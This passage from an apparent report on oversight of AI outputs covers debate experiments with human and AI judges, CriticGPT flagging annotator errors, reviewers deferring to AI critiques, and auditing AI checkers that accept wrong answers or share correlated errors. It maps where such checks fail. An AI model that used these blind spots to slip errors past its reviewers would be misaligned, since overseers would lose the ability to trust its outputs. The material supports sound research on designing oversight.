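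Carro and colleagues found that majority votes by human judges rose from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. Votes weighted by each judge's confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are the largest improvements in the study, partly because the groups started so low. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so an unweighted majority vote was only about one percentage point better than a single judge.

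Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards. Among panels of identical AI judges, requiring consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In the panels of three that did not have to agree, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer did. This is another reason to record each person's verdict before any discussion.

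Reviewers' stated confidence could also help determine which verdicts to audit. When Carro and colleagues kept only human verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. But if reviewers learn that low confidence leads to an audit, they have a reason to claim more confidence than they feel.

### Using AI to check human judgments

An AI can check every judgment, so reviewers would have no unchecked work to skim. OpenAI tried something similar in 2024 by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person checked the answer again using the critique, and in 24% of those cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second annotator gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

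The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general, so the difference doesn't show that the critiques made people four times better at finding errors. Some people may also have trusted a critique without checking it. The result is still useful to a company with little expert time, because it suggests that AI can point experts to judgments worth rechecking.

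Reviewers may start to defer to the AI as they would to a human auditor. In a study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original human reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have pulled the ratings together, though four people are too few to rule out chance. The study also had an AI infer ratings from the original reviewers' comments. It inferred 6, 8, 6 and 8, so a person could look again at the reviews where the inferred and actual ratings differed.

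A company can test whether reviewers verify critiques or just believe them by occasionally giving them a false one. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which reports experiments with AI judges, recommends auditing whether the judge verifies critiques and whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the institute's research agenda, lists as an open question whether people tend to ignore AI help or follow it too closely.

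The AI checker also needs to be audited, because people may prefer its reviews even when it makes mistakes. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a survey at a large AI conference, respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, yet the AI misread some equations and tables. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges imitating particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. But Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit from debate for AI judges. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges, and 60–65% of the mistakes made by the best three were wrong answers they accepted. A checker with that tendency would miss many of the errors that a hurried reviewer had approved.

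Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with shared weights, training processes or data may make correlated mistakes. A company should therefore be wary of using one copy of a model to check people's judgments of another copy's work. When the AI checker and the human reviewer disagree, an expert can decide without knowing which verdict came from the AI. The company should also send the expert a random sample of cases on which the checker and reviewer agree, because otherwise it would never find the errors that both missed.
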